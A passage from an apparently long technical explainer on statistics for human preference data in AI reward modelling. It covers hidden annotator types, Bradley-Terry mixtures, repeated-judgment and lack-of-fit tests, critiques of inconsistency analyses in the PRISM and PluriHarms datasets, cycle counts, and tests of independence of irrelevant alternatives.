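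The theorem holds only if extreme weights are not too common, the answers vary enough in their features, and the weights are unrelated to which answers people see. The last condition could easily fail if operators wrote their own prompts, since people with different tastes would probably ask about different things. The theorem also assumes that the formula for the noise is known. Without that assumption, the two camps could not be distinguished from identical operators who chose at random with probabilities of 70%, 0% and 30%, because both would produce the same favourites. Three-way choices can therefore reveal how tastes vary only once someone has specified the noise.

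Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose once among phrases from a personality dataset, and an algorithm sorted the people into types and trained a model for each. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the opposed types correctly predicted 58% of that type's preferences, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. For the third type, three-way choices did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. Models trained on much more data with the true types labelled reached 71% to 77%. The third option therefore helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicted, but a single choice per person still left most of the structure unrecovered.

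### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

Pairwise votes can sometimes reveal hidden types if there are enough options and the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model. The table above already rules out identical operators with Bradley-Terry noise. If such operators chose detailed over medium 70% of the time and medium over short 70% of the time, they would choose detailed over short about 84% of the time, but the table shows 70%.

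Recovering the types themselves is harder. In a *mixture* of two Bradley-Terry models, each operator belongs to one of two types, each with its own scores. With $n$ options there are $2(n-1)$ score gaps to find, plus the share of operators in each type, which makes $2n - 1$ unknowns. The data contain one win rate per pair, or $n(n-1)/2$. Four options give six win rates for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five options give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

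Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that five options are enough for the win rates to determine both types in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. If operators instead pick their favourite of three, four options are enough. The proof uses algebraic geometry to count the solutions of the equations, and settled a question that had been open for years.

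The exceptions matter more than "vanishingly small" suggests, because they include the mirror-image camps from the previous example. Operators who disagree mainly about one thing, such as whether an answer should be cautious or forthcoming, could be close to mirror images. In theory, win rates from a population near an exception would distinguish the candidate explanations, but this might take an enormous number of votes. Zhang and colleagues assume exact win rates and don't address how many votes would be needed.

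*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that many other cases remain open. Full rankings are much more informative than pairwise choices. If every operator ranks the same ten options and each type follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, a mixture of up to 24 types is identifiable outside a similarly small set of exceptions. The review describes methods for fitting mixtures as mostly empirical, since the likelihood can have several peaks and an algorithm may stop at the wrong one.

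### Data that break the tie

Showing operators the same comparison twice removes some of the ambiguity, because people in the two-camps world never change their answer, while people in the same-odds world often do. Letting operators decline to choose identifies the coin-toss world, where 60% of them would presumably decline. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that drew the same single votes but called for different responses: averaging out noise, giving different people different answers, or asking for more information. A rule that used only the single votes did little better than guessing. Adding either repeats or the option to abstain resolved part of the confusion, and adding both reliably led to the right response.

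Developers can also record who made each choice, even if only by an arbitrary code number that links one person's votes on different questions. If the people who prefer detailed answers about medicine also prefer them about law, their choices reflect a lasting preference. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that, outside a small set of exceptions, observing the same people on three occasions is enough to recover both the hidden types and how each type chooses. Learning one person's individual weights takes many more choices. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, the number of sufficiently varied comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of features in the reward model, and would be very large for a realistic model. Even developers who want only averages need some information about who voted. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms the earlier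 finding that anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal an option's average value to people.

All these methods can show that a hidden difference exists, but they don't identify its cause. To find the cause, the developer has to record possible causes (*covariates*). The most useful ones describe the person or the occasion. A fixed property of an answer, such as its length, adds nothing to a model that gives each answer its own score, because the score already includes its effect. In the hurry world, asking operators whether they were short of time would be enough. With 100 operators in each group, the detailed answer would get about 50% of the votes in one group and 90% in the other, and the standard error of that difference would be only about 6 percentage points. If the form asked for their age instead, and age were unrelated to hurry, both age groups would be near 70% and the hurry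 world would still look like noise.

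## What do repeated judgments reveal?

Suppose the developer shows the 200 operators the same two answers again a week later. If an operator picks the detailed answer with probability $p$ each time, and the second choice does not depend on the first, the two choices match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 for someone who picks at random and 1 for someone who never changes their mind. *Repeat agreement*, the share of operators who make the same choice both times, should be close to the average of this probability over all operators. If $p$ has mean $m$ and variance $V$ across operators, the average of $p^2$ is $m^2 + V$, so

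$$\text{repeat agreement} = 1 - 2m + 2(m^2 + V) = 1 - 2m(1-m) + 2V$$

The developer can estimate $m$ from the first round of votes. With $m$ at 0.7, repeat agreement would be 0.58 if all operators were alike. Anything above that comes from $V$, the lasting differences between them. ($V$ is a quarter of the variance $\tau$ used earlier, because the votes there counted as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1.)

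| World | Chance of choosing the detailed answer | $V$ | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-odds | 0.7 for everyone | 0 | 0.58 |
| Hurry, always the same people | 0.5 for half, 0.9 for half | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Coin-toss | 1 for 40%, 0.5 for 60% | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Two-camps | 1 for 70%, 0 for 30% | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The four worlds produce the same split of single votes but differ in how often repeated votes agree. In the hurry world, the first choice helps predict the second. Of the operators who first chose the detailed answer, 76% choose it the second time, compared with 57% of those who first chose the short one. In the same-odds world, both figures are 70%.

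### How many repeats it takes

Ten repeats are usually enough to tell the two-camps world from the same-odds world. If all ten operators stick to their first choice, the same-odds world is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time.

The hurry world is much harder to detect because its repeat agreement is only 8 percentage points higher. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about

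$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42} + 0.84\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34}}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 290$$

repeated comparisons, taking the 70% vote share as known. Asking all 200 operators once more would detect the difference only about 64% of the time. Telling the hurry world from the coin-toss world would take more than 1,000 repeats, so it would be cheaper to let operators say they have no preference.

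A large project can afford this many repeated judgments. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether human feedback reflects real preferences, recommends repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items. In its example, this adds 500 judgments and $250 to a job of 10,000 judgments costing $5,000. The paper also suggests that 15 to 20 repeats per annotator are enough to estimate each person's consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, the standard error of one person's agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, so the developer could spot someone who answers at random among very consistent colleagues, but could not rank ordinary annotators.

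### When the variable changes between sessions

Repeat agreement in the hurry world reaches 0.66 only if the same people are in a hurry both times. Suppose instead that everyone is in a hurry half the time, and that being in a hurry one week doesn't predict being in a hurry the next. Each operator then chooses the detailed answer 70% of the time overall, and repeat agreement falls back to 0.58. Hurry affects the votes as much as before, but the repeat test doesn't detect it, so the developer concludes that the disagreement is noise.

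More generally, the $V$ in the formula should be the covariance between an operator's probabilities at the two showings. It equals the variance only if those probabilities stay the same. The test can therefore detect only causes that last from one showing to the next.

Showing operators the same pair twice in one sitting would detect the effect of hurry if the hurry lasts for the whole sitting. If agreement is 0.66 within a sitting and 0.58 a week later, something is probably changing between sittings. But operators may also remember their first choice and repeat it to appear consistent. In the same-odds world, only 19% of operators would need to do this to raise agreement to 0.66. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items between the two showings, and using separate sessions where possible. This reduces the influence of memory but lets more of the operator's circumstances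 change.

### Lack of fit and pure error

Statisticians use repeats in a similar way to check regression models. A model's *residuals* are the differences between its predictions and what people did. Part of each residual is *pure error*, the variation between repeated judgments of the same case. If the residuals are larger than pure error can explain, the model has *lack of fit*.

Suppose one operator rates four answers twice each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The operator likes long answers to medical questions and short answers to casual ones. The learner's only input is the answer's length, so its best prediction is 60 for every answer.

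| Question | Answer | First rating | Second rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Long | 78 | 82 | 60 |
| Medical | Short | 38 | 42 | 60 |
| Casual | Long | 42 | 38 | 60 |
| Casual | Short | 82 | 78 | 60 |

The squared residuals add up to 3,232. Each of the eight ratings is 2 points from the average of its pair, so pure error accounts for 8 × 2², or 32. The other 3,200 is lack of fit.

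To compare pure error and lack of fit fairly, the test divides each by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information behind it. Pure error has four (eight ratings minus four averages), and lack of fit has two (four averages minus the intercept and slope of the learner's line). This gives 8 for pure error and 1,600 for lack of fit, a ratio of 200. If the errors were normally distributed and the model were correct, the ratio would exceed 6.9 only one time in twenty. Without repeats, the operator's ratings would seem to vary by about 20 points, when they really vary by about 3.

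The result depends on what counts as a repeat. If the developer had treated any two answers of the same length as repeats, all 3,232 would have counted as pure error, and the developer would have missed the role of question type. Hurry that comes and goes creates the same problem, because any cause that varies between supposed repeats counts as pure error.

The comparison also works for choices. The pure error of a choice is $p(1-p)$, and an operator changes their answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the rate of changed answers estimates the pure error. A learner that predicts 0.7 for every operator has an average squared residual of 0.21 in all four worlds. In the same-odds world, 42% of operators change their answer, so pure error is 0.21 and lack of fit is zero. In the hurry world, 34% change, so pure error is 0.17 and lack of fit is 0.04. In the two-camps world, nobody changes,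 so pure error is zero and lack of fit is 0.21. The lack of fit equals $V$ each time, so the repeat-agreement formula is the same test.

Lack of fit can occur even when no variable is missing, because a learner may have the right input but assume the wrong relationship. For example, it may assume a straight-line relationship between length and preference when operators prefer medium-length answers. Developers can rule this out by fitting a more flexible model to the same inputs. Even without repeated judgments from the same person, they can look for some kinds of lack of fit by checking whether the win rates of different pairs are compatible.

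### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised a finer division in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use the word for any unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical, so some of what they call noise counts here as a missing variable. They distinguish three components, whose variances add up to the total:

- **Level noise** is the difference between judges' averages. One operator rates everything 10 points higher than another.
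- **Stable pattern noise** is a judge's lasting reaction to particular kinds of case. One operator marks down long answers, while another marks down jokes.
- **Occasion noise** is the variation in one judge's ratings of the same case at different times.

A learner trained on ratings that don't identify the operator should count level noise as a missing variable. This is easy to fix by recording a code number for each operator and subtracting each operator's average from their ratings. Level noise mostly disappears in comparisons, because a generous operator is generous to both answers.

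Stable pattern noise is also a missing variable, and a more important one because it changes which answer an operator prefers. Occasion noise is partly chance, but some of it may depend on things a developer could record, such as the time of day or what the operator has just read. If an operator is hurried only some of the time, the effect of the hurry is part of occasion noise, so a developer who treats all occasion noise as chance will miss it.

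Separating stable patterns from occasion noise generally requires repeated judgments. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests. Each person rated each request once, so if someone gave a request an unusually low rating, the data can't show whether they would do so again.

Some indirect evidence suggests that part of the disagreement is stable. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points. When they gave it the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. But some or all of the improvement could come from learning how strict the person was in general, and differences in general strictness are level noise.

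### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues believe that many recorded preferences are not real preferences. They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. To look for such answers in AI feedback, they analysed two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, contains 8,011 conversations between people around the world and 21 language models. Participants used a slider to score the models' answers from 1 to 100.

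The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a rating difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because no one rated the same request twice. All 673 pairs of ratings came from seven pairs of requests. In four of those seven, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so annotators were right to rate them differently. Automatic measures of similarity can also miss differences that people notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one such measure gave two answers a similarity of 0.85, while human annotators rated their overall similarity at 2 out of 5.

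The three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent provide better evidence. About 17% of annotators' ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0. On average, the first version scored 15 points higher than the second. If many annotators react to the wording in the same direction, the inconsistency is systematic. Either the requests were less equivalent than the researchers thought, or wording affects the ratings and is a variable anyone could record.

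### Identical answers, different scores

In 44 of the 136 PRISM inconsistencies, the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

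These 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. The researchers don't report how many identical answers received similar scores.

The scores may also have depended on the other answers on the screen. Kirk and colleagues report that participants saw answers from up to four models together after their opening message, and two answers from their favourite model after each later message. A plain greeting might deserve a high score beside a garbled reply and a low one beside three livelier greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the person, prompt, answer and model, but not the competing answers, so they can't rule this out. If the competing answers did matter, the analysis is missing a variable, and some of the apparent non-preferences were sensible relative judgments.

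Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, because the filtering steps don't require the two scores to come from different turns of a conversation. For example, one person gave scores of 90 and 59 to the same long answer about changing the subject from slavery. Models choose their words partly at random, so this answer is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations. The model may have produced it twice when the interface requested two answers.

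The slider may explain other cases. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider starts. At least four of the published examples, including the greeting, contain a 50, which could mean the person never moved the slider.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, a figure with a similar problem. It seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. Of PRISM's 27,172 messages, 26,673 are distinct, so repeated messages could supply only a small part of that pool. Most of the pairs are probably different answers to the same message, and annotators were supposed to score those answers differently.

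PRISM records the conversation and turn for every score, so researchers could keep only true repeats, count both the consistent and inconsistent ones, and check whether scores changed when the competing answers changed.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. Since nobody rated a request twice, the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this variance by the average variance of random samples of the same size from that person's ratings.

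On average, annotators with a low ratio rated requests as 13 points more harmful than annotators with a high ratio did. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient.

But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean an annotator is inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different ratings within a theme. The ratio also varied much more between themes than between annotators (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), which would make sense if the ratio partly reflected how much the requests in each theme differed in harmfulness.

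The fixed ends of the scale could create the correlation with leniency. Suppose a lenient annotator rates eleven requests 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five most harmful requests share a theme. A strict annotator would rate each request 30 points higher if the scale did not stop at 100.

| | Ratings within the theme | Variance within the theme | Variance of all eleven | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
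| Lenient annotator | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 250 | 1,100 | 0.23 |
| Strict annotator | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 687 | 0.03 |

Both annotators are consistent, and they agree about how the requests compare. The strict annotator's ratio is much lower only because the scale's upper limit obscures the differences between the worst requests. Dividing by overall variance does not correct for this, because the limit compresses scores in the harmful theme more than scores across the whole set.

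This shows that the correlation could arise without any inconsistency. Whether it did depends on how many ratings were near the top of the scale, and the bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect on harmless themes. Repeating the analysis with only moderately harmful requests would help settle the question.

The 18.6% figure also seems to overstate how many labels change when high-ratio annotators are removed. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, excluding the high-ratio annotators changed the labels of 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Drawing only from high-ratio annotators changed another 11 labels. Only the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, is close to 18.6%.

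Even that change may have little to do with consistency. About two-thirds of the requests were meant to be borderline, so choosing a stricter group of annotators for any reason would change many of the labels. The researchers don't report how many labels change when they remove half the annotators at random. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model. If the high-ratio annotators are simply more lenient, filtering would exclude a group with a consistent view.

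### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

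Agreement was 73.9% when the participant had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This is consistent with people being less reliable when the answers are nearly tied, but with so few comparisons, the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 and could be due to chance. The overall agreement rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 57% to 79% even if all 75 comparisons were independent. Changing to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so not every disagreement was a reversal.

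Participants agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a reward model could reach between 68% and 80%. If every participant had a usual choice and made it 80% of the time, they would agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, and a model that predicted everyone's usual choice would be right 80% of the time. If instead some participants never changed their minds and the rest picked at random, the best possible accuracy would be 68%.

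The same reasoning puts the limit on accuracy at 74% to 85% for comparisons with a clear preference. The paper's reward model, which the researchers trained and tested only on such comparisons, was right 72.8% of the time. Better inputs might therefore improve its accuracy by about 1 to 12 percentage points, though this range doesn't include the uncertainty from the small number of repeats. The retest is too small to show whether the model is missing something important.

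It also can't show whether people differ in taste. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people compared the same pair, and we can't calculate how $p$ varies across people.

### Consistent misreadings

Repeat agreement measures how reliably people make the same choice, not why they make it. Suppose the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. An annotator who reads it as "supportive" this week will probably do so next week too, and choose the warmer answer both times. They may get a perfect score for consistency while judging a quality the developer didn't ask about.

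Rewording the answers or reversing their order would not expose the mistake either, because neither changes how the annotator understands the criterion. If 70% of annotators read the instruction one way and 30% another, the result looks exactly like the two-camps world. The developer would correctly conclude that a variable was missing, but might mistake it for a difference in taste and train the chatbot to give each group what it seemed to want, when the right solution was to write clearer instructions.

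Giving more weight to annotators who agree with themselves when a question is repeated could favour those who have misread the instruction. An annotator who understands the instruction but finds the choice difficult might pick the better answer 70% of the time and agree with themselves 58% of the time. One who has misread it might pick the worse answer 95% of the time but agree with themselves about 90% of the time, and would therefore get more weight.

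If all annotators share the same misreading, they may not disagree. The people who misjudged the simulated robot hand from flat images would probably have made the same mistake on a second viewing. To uncover such errors, developers need evidence beyond repeated votes, such as a second camera angle or interviews about what annotators thought they were judging.

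## Which tests show that a single score per option cannot fit the data?

A developer without repeated judgments can still check whether the win rates of different pairs are compatible. If every answer has one score, the score gap between answers A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates of A over B and B over C then determine the win rate of A over C, as in the earlier example of detailed, medium and short answers. If the votes depart from this prediction by more than chance can explain, noise around a single score cannot account for them.

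### Counting circular triads

The oldest test of this kind uses only which option won each comparison. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, sets of three options in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If someone has compared every pair once, longer cycles need no separate count because each contains a cycle of three, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) explains.

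The number of circular triads depends only on how many comparisons each option won. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with $s$ wins plays that role in $s(s-1)/2$ triads, so with $n$ options the number of circular triads is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an operator compares five answers in pairs, and the answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. Of the ten triads, 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 are in order and three are circular. Five answers allow at most five circular triads, so Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would average 2.5 circular triads, slightly fewer than this operator, and would produce a perfect ranking about 12% of the time. With seven answers, that chance drops to 0.24%.

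Circular triads in one person's single votes are mostly a sign of noise. Suppose an operator has a fixed ranking and no variable is missing, but the operator picks the better answer in each pair only 70% of the time. By Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formula for this case, a triad is circular with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, which is close to the 25% expected from random choices.

A low cycle count doesn't rule out a missing variable either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three language models decide which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients were most urgent. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. In theory, avoiding cycles within a run and staying consistent between runs can be completely unrelated. A judge who picked a random ranking each morning and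 followed it all day would never produce a cycle within a day, and neither would an operator who judged by helpfulness on Monday and by harmlessness on Tuesday. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that counting cycles cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias.

Cycles are better evidence when each pair has many votes and the developer compares majorities, because chance may reverse a single vote but will rarely reverse a large majority.

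### Measuring the misfit

Majorities still don't show how much each option wins by. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests that use these margins. Its main tests are for comparisons that produce a number, such as a margin of victory or a rating of how much better one answer is.

Suppose operators rate A better than B by 3 points on average, B better than C by 1, and A better than C by 1. No scores can produce these margins, because A would have to lead C by 3 + 1 = 4. The best-fitting scores put A 2 points above both B and C, which leaves a residual of 1 point on every pair. Singh and Davidov call the part that scores can explain *linear* and the rest *cyclic*. Here the cyclic part is a 1-point advantage for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Kendall and Smith's count misses it because, once the linear part is added, A beats both B and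 C, and B beats C.

The test statistic adds up the squared residuals, weighted by the number of comparisons:

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ is the average margin of $i$ over $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons behind it, and the $\hat\mu$ are the fitted scores. With ten comparisons per pair, the example gives $R = 30$. If the noise is normal with the same variance in every comparison and the scores are adequate, $R$ divided by that variance follows a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of compared pairs minus the number of score gaps to fit, which is 3 − 2 = 1 here. With a noise variance of 4, the statistic is 30/4 = 7.5, well above 3.84, the value it would exceed only 5% of the time if the scores were adequate.

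The test cannot detect a bad fit when the comparisons form a *tree*, a network that connects all the options without any closed loop. With $K$ options, a tree has $K-1$ pairs and the scores have $K-1$ independent differences, so the scores can fit every pair's average exactly. Developers often compare each new chatbot only with the same baseline, which forms a tree, so they can never discover from those comparisons that a single score per chatbot is wrong.

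Singh and Davidov ran simulations with 30 options and ten comparisons per pair, adding two overlapping cycles that affected only 5 of the 435 pairs. Their test detected the misfit 82% of the time. Kendall and Smith's test detected it 7.8% of the time, hardly more than its false-alarm rate of about 5%, and a version of that test that used the margins detected it 50% of the time.

A developer who suspects particular options can do better still by directing the test at them, provided the suspicion is accurate. In another simulation, with three weak cycles, a test directed at exactly the right options found the cycles 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test. When the cycles were twice as strong, the general test almost always found them, but a test directed at mostly the wrong options found them only 35% of the time.

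Singh and Davidov also applied the test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association results. It rejected a single strength per team in every season, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.0002 in all the others. A team that loses its best player in January meets some opponents at full strength and others without that player, so its results may not fit one strength for the season. The date would then be a missing variable, and the rejections need not mean that some teams are permanently good at beating stronger opponents. The teams in cycles also changed considerably between seasons. About 51% of those in cycles one season were in cycles the next, compared with 39% of the other teams.

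### Three groups in a cycle

For votes, which have no margins, the usual Pearson chi-square test can similarly check whether a single score per option fits. Suppose a third of operators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each pair receives 60 votes, 20 from each group, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Pair | Choice of A, B, C group | Choice of B, C, A group | Choice of C, A, B group | Votes | Bradley-Terry fit |
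|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | 40–20 | 30–30 |
| B against C | B | B | C | 40–20 | 30–30 |
| C against A | A | C | C | 40–20 | 30–30 |

Every answer wins 60 of its 120 comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal and every fitted probability is one half. The test squares the difference between each observed and expected count and divides it by the expected count:

$$\chi^2 = 3 \times \left(\frac{(40-30)^2}{30} + \frac{(20-30)^2}{30}\right) = 20$$

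The test has one degree of freedom because there are three pairs and two score gaps. If operators followed a single score per answer with Bradley-Terry noise, a value this large would occur about once in 130,000 datasets.

The developer can therefore reject noise around a single score, but cannot yet conclude that there are three groups, because identical operators choosing at random with these odds would produce the same votes. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer could ask each operator to judge all three pairs. If there are three groups, no operator's own votes would contain a cycle, so the cycle could only come from combining the votes of operators who want different things.

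The test would miss two equal groups with opposite rankings, A, B, C and C, B, A. Like the mirror-image camps described earlier, they split every pair evenly, so the single-score model fits perfectly and chi-square is zero. The test can also miss groups when the scores are unequal, because for any set of Bradley-Terry win rates, some mixture of people with fixed rankings produces the same rates. A good fit therefore does not show that no variable is missing.

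If the A, B, C group makes up 70% of operators, as in the two-camps world, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 42–18. The best Bradley-Terry fit is about 64% for neighbouring answers and 76% for A against C, which gives a chi-square of about 3.1. The developer would need around 150 votes per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

But this misfit could also come from the model's logistic curve. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, warns that a curve fixed in advance may be wrong, and instead estimates the curve along with the scores, requiring only that a larger score gap never lowers the higher-scoring answer's chance of winning. A curve that gave the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance whatever the gap would fit these votes exactly. No curve that meets this requirement could fit the 40–20 cycle, because A would have to score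 above B, B above C, and C above A. So a cycle among large majorities is stronger evidence against a single score than a poor Bradley-Terry fit alone.

### How small a misfit can a test detect?

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, worked out how far win probabilities must be from the Bradley-Terry model before a test can reliably detect the difference. Their *separation distance* is, up to a constant factor, the typical gap between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons per pair, the smallest reliably detectable distance is of the order of

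$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

They proved that their test achieves this and that, when every pair is compared, no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair halves the detectable distance. Quadrupling the number of options also halves it, because each extra option creates more loops to check for a misfit, but the total number of comparisons then grows about sixteenfold.

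For each pair, their statistic estimates the quantity

$$\left((\pi_i + \pi_j)\,p_{ij} - \pi_j\right)^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $j$ beats $i$ and the $\pi$ are the options' estimated strengths. In the Bradley-Terry model $p_{ij}$ equals $\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, so the quantity is zero. Estimating the square of $p_{ij}$ without bias takes at least two votes on the same pair, and the statistic leaves out pairs with only one. This is the problem of pure error again. If the model predicts 50%, a single vote has a squared residual of 0.25 whichever option wins, so by itself it says nothing about fit.

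The theory doesn't supply the exact cut-off for rejecting the model. Makur and Singh obtain one by shuffling the data in two ways that would make no difference if the Bradley-Terry model were true:

- **Order swaps.** They pool the "A against B" and "B against A" results for each pair, then divide them at random between the two orders.
- **Loop reversals.** They find a chain of results in which, say, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and replace it with its reverse.

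The second shuffle works because a loop and its reverse are equally likely under the model. If the strengths are $a$, $b$ and $c$, both have probability $abc/((a+b)(b+c)(c+a))$. But in the three-group example, the loop has probability (2/3)³ and its reverse (1/3)³, so the loop is eight times as likely. After many shuffles, the developer recalculates the statistic, then repeats the process to collect more values. The developer rejects the model if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

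Makur and Singh tried the test on matches between fifteen American football teams. The model fitted a few recent years of results quite well but failed over longer periods, which they attribute to changes in the teams' strength.

### Adding another option

Choices among three or more options allow a different test. If operators follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to larger sets, the ratio between the chances of choosing any two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).

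Suppose 70% of operators want detail and 30% want brevity, and the developer adds a near-copy of the detailed answer. Under IIA, the original detailed answer and the short one would keep their 7:3 ratio, and the copy would do as well as the original, so the shares would be 41%, 41% and 18%. But the operators who want detail split evenly between the two detailed answers, so the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%. The ratio of the original detailed answer to the short one falls to 7:6, which reveals the hidden division among operators.

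The most direct test compares such ratios between two-way and three-way choices. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Luce considered this test when he introduced the axiom and calculated that it would take thousands of choices. Detecting a violation as large as the one above would take far fewer.

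Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a more general test in 1984. The analyst estimates how much weight people give to features such as detail, first from all the choices and then after removing one option and everyone who chose it. If IIA holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

$$H = (\hat b_r - \hat b_f)^\top (V_r - V_f)^{-1} (\hat b_r - \hat b_f)$$

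where $\hat b_f$ and $\hat b_r$ are the weights from the full and reduced data, and $V_f$ and $V_r$ are their estimated variances. In large samples $H$ should follow a chi-square distribution.

The test can miss an obvious violation. With a single weight for detail, the three-way choices above give a weight of ln(35/30), or 0.15. Removing the copy and the people who chose it leaves 35 people who chose the detailed option and 30 who chose the short one, so the weight is again 0.15 and the test detects no violation. Seshadri and Ugander review simulations in which this test and related ones often rejected IIA when it was true, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

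Seshadri and Ugander then showed that any test able to detect every possible failure of IIA among all subsets of $n$ options needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with $n$, roughly doubling for every two options added. The number grows so fast because IIA can fail in any set of options, and each set adds new ways for it to fail. For pairs alone, their lower bound grows only in proportion to $n$, which agrees with Makur and Singh's threshold. These bounds describe the worst case, so a developer looking for one particular violation may need much less data.

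IIA can also be violated without differences between people. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more attractive when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle choice. The missing variable is then the set of competing answers, which the developer can easily record.

### Home advantage and the order of answers

A team's chance of beating an opponent often depends on where they play, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model does not account for this. Makur and Singh's test can detect the effect because they treat home and away matches as separate comparisons. They applied the test to one-day internationals played by eight cricket teams from 1999 to 2017, and the model failed it over most of the periods they examined. They attribute this partly to a marked home advantage.

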